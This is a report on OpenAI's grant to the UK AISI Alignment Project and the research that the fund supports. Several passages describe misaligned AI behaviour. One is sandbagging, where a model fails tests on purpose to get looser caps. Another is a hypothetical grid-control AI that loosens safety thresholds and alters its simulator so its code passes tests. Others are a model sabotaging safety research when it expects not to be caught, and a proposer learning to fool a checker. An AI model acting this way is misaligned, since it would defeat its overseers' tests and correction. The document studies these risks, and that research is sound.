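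### Does company money change research findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review done under Cochrane's strict published methods, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). For example, if half of the independently funded studies of a treatment had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. Industry-sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often.

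The two groups of studies were similar on the usual checks for bias, except that industry studies more often did a good job of keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Worse methods therefore did not obviously explain the difference. A company can still get a flattering result from a well-run trial, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving an unwelcome result unpublished, and reviewers who check only a study's methods may miss this.

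There is less evidence about AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be identified had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared the companies' strategy with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of academics, but did not test whether the money changed anyone's results.

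The medical figures probably overstate the risk for the Alignment Project. A drug company that sponsors a trial often owns the product, helps design the study and has some control over publication. In the Alignment Project, AISI set the questions and ran the selection, the researchers proposed their own methods, and most of the money came from other backers. OpenAI also has no single product whose approval depends on the outcome. The comparison fits better for projects that test OpenAI's models directly, because the results could embarrass the company.

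Pooling money from many backers protects researchers from the private interests of any one donor. OpenAI, for example, would struggle to turn the fund against Anthropic while Anthropic is also a backer. Pooling protects less against bias toward interests that the companies share. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon might all dislike research showing that today's models are too dangerous to release.

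Even a full list of the projects OpenAI paid for would not show whether its money had biased the results. With about 12 projects in one group and 48 in the other, a difference as large as the one in medicine would be smaller than the variation expected from chance. Reading the projects' questions and checking whether unwelcome results appear would tell us more than counting favourable findings.

### Does AISI depend too much on the companies it tests?

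AISI tests models from OpenAI and other developers, and some of those companies pay into its research fund. An institute that needs a company's goodwill might write a less critical report or delay publishing an unfavorable finding. No source shows that AISI has done this for OpenAI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably depends more on access to AI companies' models than on OpenAI's grant. The grant is for research projects, and neither OpenAI nor AISI described it as payment for testing. If OpenAI withdrew a promised instalment, the researchers waiting for their monthly payments would suffer before AISI's testing staff did. AISI offers its staff "priority access to top models" and says it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These links help it test models well, but they also give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies.

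When the fund launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted whether voluntary coalitions could keep up with the technology while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. OpenAI's grant did not change who controlled access, since the company announced money but no new access.

Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, raised a different concern in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). He welcomed the investment but warned that making British AI too dependent on foreign technology companies could give them influence over the country's data and infrastructure. Boost has a commercial reason to say this, since Civo competes with the American cloud companies. His warning applies better to the Amazon Web Services credits, which have researchers use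 an American company's computers, than to OpenAI's cash.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, sets a stricter limit on money. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models and computing credits. That policy removes one reason to please the companies, but METR still needs their permission to examine unreleased systems. AISI could adopt a similar rule by keeping company money out of any fund it leads. In the first round, that would have meant giving up OpenAI's money, enough for about 12 projects on the estimate above, plus whatever Microsoft and Anthropic contributed. AISI would still have depended on the companies just as much for access.

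## What research does the fund pay for?

The Alignment Project funds work ranging from mathematical proofs about AI training to experiments on existing models. By early December 2026, few of the first 60 projects had published results, and no public record linked OpenAI's money to any of them. The early papers include a theory of how to give AI systems incentives to be honest, a mathematical definition of catastrophe, and an experiment in which a small amount of conflicting data undid most of a model's earlier training.

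### The research agenda

Some of the fund's projects are about control, which means restricting and monitoring AI systems that may attempt harm. Most of the projects described here are about designing systems that don't attempt harm.

*Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project's agenda for applicants, divides both subjects into problems for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

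| Field | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Computational complexity theory | Proofs of when a weaker supervisor can check a stronger AI's work, and of when no method could |
| Economics and game theory | Rules and rewards that make honesty the best choice for an AI with goals of its own |
| Learning theory | Predictions of what a model will learn in training and how it will behave in new situations |
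| Cognitive science | A better understanding of the mistakes people make when they judge an AI's work |
| Information theory and cryptography | Limits on what a model can hide, such as secret messages or a trigger for bad behaviour |
| Empirical research | Benchmarks, and tests of whether oversight methods work on real models |

Debate is an example of what complexity theory might contribute. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Researchers hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer, just as a juror can reach a verdict without investigating the crime. A dishonest debater might still win by making its argument too tangled to check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a newer version that deals with this, and reports that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much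 computing power as a dishonest one.

Some of those assumptions are hard to meet. For example, the proof sometimes needs several independent pieces of evidence for a claim, but the Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human judges share many biases. An AI could offer ten arguments that look independent but all exploit the same bias. The fund invites researchers to find out when evidence is independent and whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

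AISI divided the agenda by discipline because its researchers wanted to turn gaps in alignment into well-defined problems for experts who had never worked on the subject, as they explained in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. An economist can then contribute without first becoming a machine learning researcher.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, starts with the data an AI system learns from. Language models learn from web text that mixes facts with opinions, jokes and lies, and they may pick up people's bad habits along with their knowledge.

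According to the AI Security Institute, LawZero's "contextualization" system tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is. For example, a model might learn that an anonymous forum user predicted a share price would rise, rather than that the price will rise. This should help the model separate fact from opinion, and treat manipulative writing as something people do rather than as an example to follow in its own answers.

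Scientist AI also divides its reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should assess claims without pursuing aims in the world, because a checker with no aims would have no reason to deceive anyone.

In its description, the AI Security Institute mentions this restriction only for the checker. If training rewards the proposer for hypotheses that pass, the proposer may learn to write persuasive hypotheses instead of true ones. Researchers study this problem as a "prover-verifier game", and the fund's agenda still lists which tasks allow a guarantee as an open question. A readable exchange may also leave out some of what determined the answer.

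AISI did not publish a test for whether the project succeeded. A convincing test would involve training a proposer to fool the checker and counting how many false hypotheses the checker accepted. LawZero would also have to show that the system was still useful, since a checker that rejected every hypothesis would pass that test.

### Incentives for an AI whose goals are unknown

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for people who have private information. An auctioneer, for instance, doesn't know what each bidder would pay but can choose rules that make honest bidding worthwhile. Their grant is for applying these ideas to AI systems.

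*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) acknowledges support from an Alignment Project grant. The paper describes an AI by its goals, abilities and knowledge, none of which the developer knows for certain. The developer tests the AI, or asks it to report on itself, and sets its rewards or permissions based on the result. Andrew Koh lists affiliations with Columbia and Google DeepMind, so the work is not entirely separate from the frontier labs.

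A capable AI can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak AI can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into the theory. They prove that the developer need only consider rules under which the AI reports honestly and then follows instructions, and they determine exactly which behaviour such rules can produce.

Their sandbagging example uses a single number for the AI's action. The right action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows what it is. A biased AI aims too high by an amount b, and the cost to the developer is the square of the error. The developer can set a cap, a, on the AI's actions, much like a spending limit. A low cap restrains a biased AI but also blocks high actions when they are right. The benefit of raising the cap slightly is

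(1 − a)² − b²

which reaches zero at a = 1 − b. An AI with a bias of 0.3 should therefore have a cap of 0.7, and one with a bias of 0.1 a cap of 0.9, if it is capable of acting that high.

A problem arises if more capable systems are also more biased. In one of the paper's cases, an AI's bias is 0.4 times its capability, minus 0.1. A system with capability 0.8 then has a bias of 0.22 and an ideal cap of 0.78, while one with capability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and an ideal cap of 0.7. If the developer used those caps, the stronger system would fail some tests on purpose to get the looser cap. Testing is therefore useless, and the developer's best option is a single cap for all systems. That cap would be about 0.75 if capabilities were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

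If bias falls as capability rises, the developer can give the strongest systems the most freedom. Those systems then have no reason to hide their ability, and weaker systems can't fake it, so testing works as well as if the developer had full information from the start. Frontier labs' safety policies often do the opposite, requiring stricter safeguards as measured capabilities rise. There are good reasons for that, but on this theory it gives a strategic model a reason to underperform on tests deliberately.

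Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak AI that supervises a stronger one. They design a set of reward schedules for the supervisor to choose from, so that its best choice leads the stronger system to do what the human wants, even if the developer doesn't know how biased either AI is. The result assumes that the supervisor can see the stronger system's bias, but detecting that bias is much of what makes the problem hard in practice. It also assumes that preferences are simple and stable. They call their examples "deliberately stylized" and hope that experiments will follow. A good test would vary how much freedom a model gets for a low score and check whether it underperforms when the theory predicts it will.

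The other part of the project is "memory design", the study of what an AI should remember or forget. A developer can repeat a test without leaving the model any memory of earlier attempts, which an employer can't do when interviewing a job candidate. A deceptive model then has to answer without access to what it said before. The September paper has no section on memory design. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from another group working on oversight, cited that paper the same month.

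### Energy Conserving Descent

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Ordinary gradient descent uses the rule

new w = w − h∇L(w)

where w stands for the parameters, L is the loss (a measure of error), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and h is the step size. The procedure goes downhill until the ground is flat. Many different solutions may have equally low loss, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will reach. This matters for alignment if some of them behave well outside training and others don't.

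Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which G. Bruno De Luca and Silverstein developed, treats the parameters as an object that moves without friction. It gives the object a momentum, p, and uses V for the loss measured from roughly its lowest possible value. In simplified form, the version they published in 2022 repeats two steps:

new p = p − (h/2)(V/E + E/V)∇V

new w = w + h(V/E) × new p

The energy, E = √(V(V + p²)), stays constant apart from small numerical errors. Gradient descent conserves no such quantity, and standard momentum methods lose energy until they settle. ECD keeps moving, but its speed never exceeds √V, so it slows down where the loss is low. An ordinary frictionless ball rolling in a bowl, by contrast, moves fastest at the bottom.

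ECD therefore spends most of its time among good solutions, and the amount of time follows a formula. If the motion is chaotic enough to explore everywhere it can reach, the time it spends near a point is proportional to

V^(−n/2) × (E² − V²)^((n−2)/2)

where n is the number of parameters. When V is much smaller than E, halving V multiplies the time by about 2^(n/2), which is 32 for a model with only ten parameters.

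The Stanford team plans to test ECD at a meaningful scale, and to see whether changing a transformer's attention blocks, which relate words to one another, makes training faster and better. The AI Security Institute did not specify which version of ECD the team would use. The team will also examine whether predictability lets developers steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", which is the important test for alignment.

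The formula alone isn't enough for that, because it depends on the loss and not on alignment. It gives an aligned solution and a misaligned one the same weight if they have the same loss, although a type of solution that occupies more of the space gets more weight in total. Researchers would need to find a measurable difference between aligned and misaligned solutions and add it to V. The formula also describes motion over a very long time, and a model with billions of parameters may explore only a tiny part of the space before training ends.

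### A mathematical model of misalignment

Benjamin Van Roy's project will build a general model of how training can produce a misaligned AI that poses a catastrophic risk, according to *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E). Theorists usually measure how far an AI falls short of the best possible result. This is an obstacle because an assistant that does 90% of the good it could do and one that destroys a city both fall short, and the model has to distinguish between them.

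Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The baseline value, B, is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI. The orthogonal value, O, is how well they would go if the world followed a simple course unrelated to what people want. Past human effort has usually made the world better than that, so B is normally higher than O. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

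V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B

Roughly, η is the share of the benefits of human activity that the AI has undone. The paper's example is a 48-by-48 grid with one especially good square and one especially bad one. People have brought the world close to the good square and are still moving it closer. B is about 7.8 and O is 0, so an AI that reduced the value to 3.9 would have undone half the benefit. A robot that broke a vase might reduce it to 7.79, which is harmful but far from catastrophic.

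Marklund and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute and the Huxley Foundation for grants but do not name the Alignment Project. They report that key ideas for one of the proofs came from AI tools. The paper offers a definition but does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

The same researchers had tackled part of that question in March, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They must have done most of that work before the grant, which AISI had announced only in February. They study a very capable AI with a fixed goal based only on outcomes. In one example, an AI runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The developer can correct that goal once the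 fault is found, but there may be too many possible faults to find them all in advance.

Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about human preferences that the developer must supply to make such a goal safe:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve, if it tried. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what the AI would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. The maximum performance is 1.

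The minimum can be small or enormous. If acceptable performance is 0.5, the comparison figure for an unrelated goal is 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by arguing that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the developer would need to describe millions or billions of them in case some proved unattainable. The theorem is sound, but the prohibitive figure depends on these informal estimates.

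The proof also assumes that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows the AI to generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real preferences are more regular than that. Somebody who dislikes blackouts in London, for example, probably dislikes them in Leeds. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves other forms of generalisation to future work.

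A more encouraging theorem shows that, under mild conditions, however little information the developer can supply, some goal will make the AI beneficial if the developer limits how hard the AI optimises. The theorem does not specify where to set that limit. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version.

### What do people's choices reveal?

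John Duchi leads a separate Stanford project, "(Mis)aligned Preferences", with Ramesh Johari and Van Roy. According to Stanford MS&E, they will study what data an AI needs to reflect honest human preferences. No paper from the project appears to have come out by early December 2026, but Van Roy's earlier work shows why the question is difficult.

Developers often ask people to choose between two examples of AI behaviour, then train a model to predict the choices. But someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that a standard method can mistake what people want as a means for what they want for its own sake, with bad results. Their example has three states, which an invented fishing crew can illustrate.

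Each day the crew waits for good weather, prepares its boat or lands a catch. On each day of waiting, there is a one-in-ten chance that it can prepare the boat the next day. After a day of preparation, it can either go fishing or prepare for another day, and after a catch it goes back to waiting. The owner gets nothing from a day of waiting, loses 0.1 on each day of preparation and gains 2.5 from a catch. If the crew prepares for only one day, a full cycle takes 12 days on average and earns 2.4, or 0.2 a day.

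Suppose an AI learns what the owner wants by asking which of two days was better. The owner sensibly takes the future into account when answering. A day of preparation is unpleasant but means a catch is near. If we count future earnings above the average of 0.2 a day and set the value of waiting at zero, a catch is worth 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3, and a day of preparation is worth −0.1 − 0.2 + 2.3 = 2.0.

The standard method assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

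1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the owner's choices follow this pattern, he prefers preparation to waiting 88% of the time and a catch to preparation 57% of the time. The method works backwards from these percentages and treats the results as the owner's immediate rewards.

| | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A day of waiting | 0 | 0 |
| A day of preparation | −0.1 | 2.0 |
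| A day with a catch | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Average per day if the crew goes fishing | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Average per day if it prepares forever | −0.1 | 2.0 |

An AI that maximised the learned score would keep the crew preparing the boat and never let them fish. The owner was honest and every answer was reasonable, but the score counted preparation as an end in itself rather than as a means to fishing.

More answers of the same kind would not help, because the AI would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Marklund and colleagues prove this for unlimited data when people compare single steps from the same starting point. Comparing longer sequences produces a mixture of true reward and future value, and in the fishing example the AI goes wrong once future value makes up about 16% of that mixture. Duchi's team might find that different questions work better, such as how the owner would feel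 about a day of preparation if no fishing followed.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many of the choices companies collect may not express a preference at all, and proposes checking whether each person answers consistently. People's choices also may not fit a single set of scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in that case the standard method finds the closest set of preferences it can represent, which may not be anyone's.

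### Experiments on existing models

The fund also pays for experiments. The Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported a test of "alignment midtraining", in which a developer trains a model on many documents about good behaviour before teaching it to act as an assistant. This is meant to teach the model general principles that it will apply in situations that later training doesn't cover.

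In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. The model could follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the charter, and another on documents about profit. Both copies then practised on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. Finally, the researchers gave both copies cases where the charter and profit conflicted.

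The charter-trained model followed the charter in 90% of these cases, so midtraining had worked. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. A similar change in the other direction reduced how often the profit-trained model chose profit from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

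The result is a little less surprising because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so those 164 were the only ones in the final stage that showed which motive to follow. But real training data contains mistakes and mixed signals, and a method is fragile if a few of them can make it fail.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would apply rules that were included in its midtraining documents but that it had never practised. Midtraining raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without examples of models following them. The researchers caution that their methods may differ from those of the frontier labs, which publish little about midtraining.

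Other funded projects test how far developers can rely on evaluations and corrections. They include the ELLIS Institute's study of test awareness and two Canadian projects described by Amii (2026), an Alberta research institute. Linglong Kong will try to correct undesirable behaviour with a statistical form of training that continues while the model is in use. Bei Jiang will adapt tools from other fields that study rare events so they can measure failures too infrequent for ordinary tests to catch.

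Published acknowledgements are little help in tracing OpenAI's money. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, list an Alignment Project grant number, which doesn't show which backer funded the grant.

### Theory or experiments?

When the fund launched, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the fund's agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The disadvantage of theory is that a proof applies to a simplified model of AI, while companies have to make real systems safe. The argument for theory is that experiments can miss some problems.

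Researchers can test only the models they have, in situations they think of. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. They warned that they might miss a model that did so only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Repeating this kind of test would not remove that doubt, but a proof that covered every strategy available to the model could.

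Andrea Lincoln, one of the fund's advisers, says on the UK AI Security Institute's site for the fund that solutions must be "robust to optimization pressure". Unlike a bridge, a capable AI might look for the weakest point in its own design. Theory can also show that a method will never work, which would save years of experiments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from May 2026, examines methods, such as debate, that split a difficult judgement into easier ones. It points out that these methods assume one person can judge every part correctly, although experts may disagree about some parts. If the judge gets such a part wrong, a guarantee about debate is worth little.

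Guarantees may also be weaker than they sound. The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory* notes that some methods promise honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction were one in a thousand, a system that made a million decisions could be dishonest in a thousand of them, and in some settings even one dishonest decision would be unacceptable. Proofs of danger have a similar limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that catastrophic goals can pass a wide class of alignment tests, but acknowledges that it does not show that training is likely to produce such goals.

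Experiments can find effects that nobody derived from theory. In one comparison by Baines and colleagues, the advantage from midtraining fell from 34 percentage points to 8 when they replaced practice on worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But if changing the training method matters that much, it is hard to know which results will apply to next year's models.

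AISI holds that strong evidence of safety needs theory, experiments and engineering together. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget. The case for theory is strongest where it makes testable predictions. Bergemann and colleagues' theory implies that a strategic model will hide its abilities only when a lower score brings more freedom, and Van Roy's work implies that models trained on people's choices will overrate preparatory steps. Researchers outside the labs could test both predictions on available models. A failed prediction would show that the theory needs work, but success on today's models would be weaker evidence about far more capable systems.

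## How does the grant compare with OpenAI's other funding of outside safety research?

The February grant is probably OpenAI's largest documented cash gift for outside alignment research. Since 2023 OpenAI has run or joined at least seven other programmes that support outside work on AI safety, broadly defined. Each was smaller, shared its costs with other donors, covered a different subject or consisted mainly of credits. The OpenAI Foundation has far more money to give, but by October 2026 it had not announced who would receive its AI safety grants.

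### The programmes side by side

OpenAI's giving comes from two organisations, the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that does its own charitable work while controlling the company and owning a large stake in it. The two are legally separate, but Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Before October 2025 the nonprofit was called OpenAI Inc., and it paid for some grants that readers of the company's website might have thought came from the company.

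The table also separates cash from credits, and pledges from payments. Pledged money may come later or in instalments.

| Programme and payer | Date | Amount | Cash or credits | Subject | Who chooses the recipients | Pledged or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (OpenAI and Eric Schmidt) | December 2023 | $10 million | Cash | Technical alignment | OpenAI | The nonprofit recorded $4.9 million in 2024 |
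| AI Safety Fund (OpenAI and at least seven others) | Late 2023 | Over $10 million | Cash | Misuse, testing and oversight of AI | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | The nonprofit recorded $1 million in 2024 |
| Mental health grants (company) | Closed by 2026 | Up to $2 million | Grants | AI and users' mental health | OpenAI | Unclear how much OpenAI paid |
| Alignment Project (company) | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Cash | Technical alignment and control | A process led by AISI | Pledged; payment dates unpublished |
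| Safety Fellowship (company) | September 2026 to February 2027 | No total announced | Stipends, computing and credits | Safety, alignment and misuse | OpenAI | Due to run until February 2027 |
| Policy grants (company) | August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million | Cash, plus credits | Economic policy and resilience | OpenAI | Awarded |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab (company) | October 2026 | £100 million | Credits and model access | Biological threats | The lab is itself the recipient | Pledged |
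| Research on AI and children (company) | November 2026 | $2 million | Cash, apparently | Effects of AI on children | Probably the research network it supports | Pledged |
| AI resilience grants (Foundation) | June 2026 | Over $130 million | Grants | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | The Foundation | Not yet final in June |

In 2026 OpenAI announced a combined $10.5 million in cash for the Alignment Project, the policy grants and the research on children. The Alignment Project's share was 71%, though including the fellows' stipends in the total would lower it slightly. The credits for the biosecurity lab were worth about $134 million at February's exchange rate, nearly 13 times the cash total.

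The table leaves out some standing schemes that have no reliable total, such as the Researcher Access Program and cybersecurity grants mentioned in Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a grants database. It also leaves out the largest sum that OpenAI linked to safety in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that the company would give AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services in the United States. That may make those services safer, but it doesn't fund research.

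### The Superalignment Fast Grants

The closest precedent for the February grant is *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme that OpenAI launched in December 2023, five months after it created the Superalignment team. OpenAI offered the money in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

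The programme asked for work on the problems the team itself was studying. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, and researchers try to understand and control what the stronger model learns from imperfect supervision. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI hoped it might lead to an AI lie detector. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work they couldn't check alone, such as a million lines of complicated code. OpenAI also welcomed other subjects, including honesty and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

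The nonprofit's tax return for 2024 is the best public record of who received the money. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists 14 "Superalignment Research" grants, totaling $4,927,000, to 13 American institutions. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each. Stanford received $524,000, Harvard $518,000 and Princeton $420,000. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, received $250,000, and the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago $230,000. The University of Michigan received two grants totaling $272,000. The other recipients were the universities of Virginia ($200,000), Texas at Austin ($180,000) and Pennsylvania ($150,000), Cornell ($150,000) and Washington University in St Louis ($133,000).

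The average grant was about $352,000, and the largest was less than half the advertised maximum. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals, so the two grants of exactly $150,000 may be student fellowships that it paid through the universities. The largest grants may each combine awards to several research groups.

It is less clear how much of the $10 million was OpenAI's own money. OpenAI did not give a breakdown in its announcement, and Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch article attributed only "a portion" to Schmidt. A commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI publicised and ran the programme. The commenter gave no source, so this is weak evidence.

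The $4.9 million on the tax return is almost exactly half of the $10 million, which fits an even split. The other $5.1 million is hard to find in the nonprofit's accounts. Its 2023 grants totalled $2.6 million, and Kindora's list of that year's recipients includes none for Superalignment. In 2025 it gave almost all its money to community organisations, as described below. Schmidt or the company may therefore have paid the rest directly, or the programme may never have spent the full amount.

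Even the $4.9 million may not have been OpenAI's money. The nonprofit received $5.0 million in contributions in 2023, the year of the announcement, and only $4,433 in 2024. Schmidt could have given his half to the nonprofit, which then passed it on to the universities. In that case, the return shows his half, and OpenAI's is missing. The published figures don't identify the donor, so the similar amounts may be a coincidence.

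If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million to the earlier programme. The $7.5 million February grant would then be at least 50% larger than that contribution, although the programme's announced total was larger than the grant.

### What the Fast Grants led to

OpenAI's Superalignment team told TechCrunch that grantees' work would be public, according to Best of AI. This is laborious to check because the tax return names each institution but not the researcher or project. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley have many people working on AI, so a paper from either university may have nothing to do with the grant. The acknowledgements in papers are a better guide. OpenAI could have made the programme much easier to assess by publishing a list of projects and their results.

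OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, the same year the nonprofit recorded the grants. The nonprofit's return does not give the month of each payment, but if applications closed early in the year, OpenAI had probably chosen the recipients before it disbanded the team. Almost half of the promised money still reached outside institutions that year, while the team itself had struggled to get computing power. This supports the idea that outside grants are better protected than an internal budget.

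The researchers lost their closest contacts at OpenAI. Leike, Sutskever and Saunders, who were among the people the company credited on the page announcing the programme, all later left. Researchers who had expected to discuss their results with the Superalignment team would have had to find someone else at OpenAI who was interested.

In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave $6.3 million, or 82% of its grants for the year, to the Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund ($1 million) and the Center for AI Safety ($333,333). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the nonprofit gave about $41 million in total in 2025. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* put the first round of the Foundation's community grants at $40.5 million. If the Foundation counted that whole round in 2025, it had only about half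 a million dollars left for everything else, so it gave alignment researchers little or nothing in the year before the February 2026 grant.

### The AI Safety Fund and earlier grants

OpenAI had put money into a shared fund before it joined the Alignment Project. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In late 2023, the four companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn among the philanthropic donors.

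The $1 million that OpenAI's nonprofit recorded in 2024 was at most a tenth of the fund. The company may have added more, or the nonprofit may have done so in another year. The $7.5 million grant in February was more than seven times the recorded $1 million and made up a fifth of the Alignment Project's larger fund.

The AI Safety Fund also chose different subjects. Its second group of grantees, 11 chosen from more than 100 applications, received over $5 million in total. Judging by their titles, seven of the projects concern biology or cybersecurity, such as detecting dangerous proteins or measuring how much AI helps an attacker. Only about three study how to oversee or control AI systems that might themselves behave badly. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

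The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum describes its review as rigorous, and nothing suggests that it favoured its members. But unlike a government institute, it answers to the developers whose models the researchers study.

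Other grants for safety research were smaller and more scattered. The Kindora database lists two grants of $333,333, apparently from 2023 (it labels the nonprofit's 2024 grants as 2025), one to the Center for AI Safety and one to Duke University for research on AI and morality. It also lists several grants of around $100,000 for experiments in giving the public a say in how AI behaves. Those experiments bear on the related question of whose wishes an AI should follow, but they wouldn't show how to make it follow them.

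### The company's smaller programmes in 2026

The Safety Fellowship is the later OpenAI programme closest in subject to the February grant. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April and asked for work on topics including evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Each fellow receives a monthly stipend and computing support, and should produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end. OpenAI did not announce a total budget or the number of places.

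Fellows are outsiders, but they are less independent of OpenAI than Alignment Project researchers are, because OpenAI selects them and its staff mentor them. They can work from home or with other fellows at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Mentors at a frontier lab could save a newcomer months of work on an idea the lab has already tried, but they may also lead fellows to adopt the lab's view of which ideas are worth trying. Even with this mentoring, fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

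A five-month fellowship also suits a different kind of research. A fellow can build a benchmark in that time but would struggle to develop and test a new theory. OpenAI called the fellowship a pilot, although it had offered year-long alignment fellowships in 2023.

In August the company gave small grants to 14 policy projects. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) put the total at $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 per project, and up to $1 million in API credits. More than 400 people and organisations had applied. Nine projects are about broadening economic opportunity, including studies of tax, employment benefits and energy. The other five are about making society more resilient.

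One of those five projects is close to alignment research. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without control, and work out when companies and governments should act on them. This could help people respond to a misaligned AI, but it would not make the AI better aligned. OpenAI chose the projects to test policy ideas it had published, though it invited applicants to challenge those ideas.

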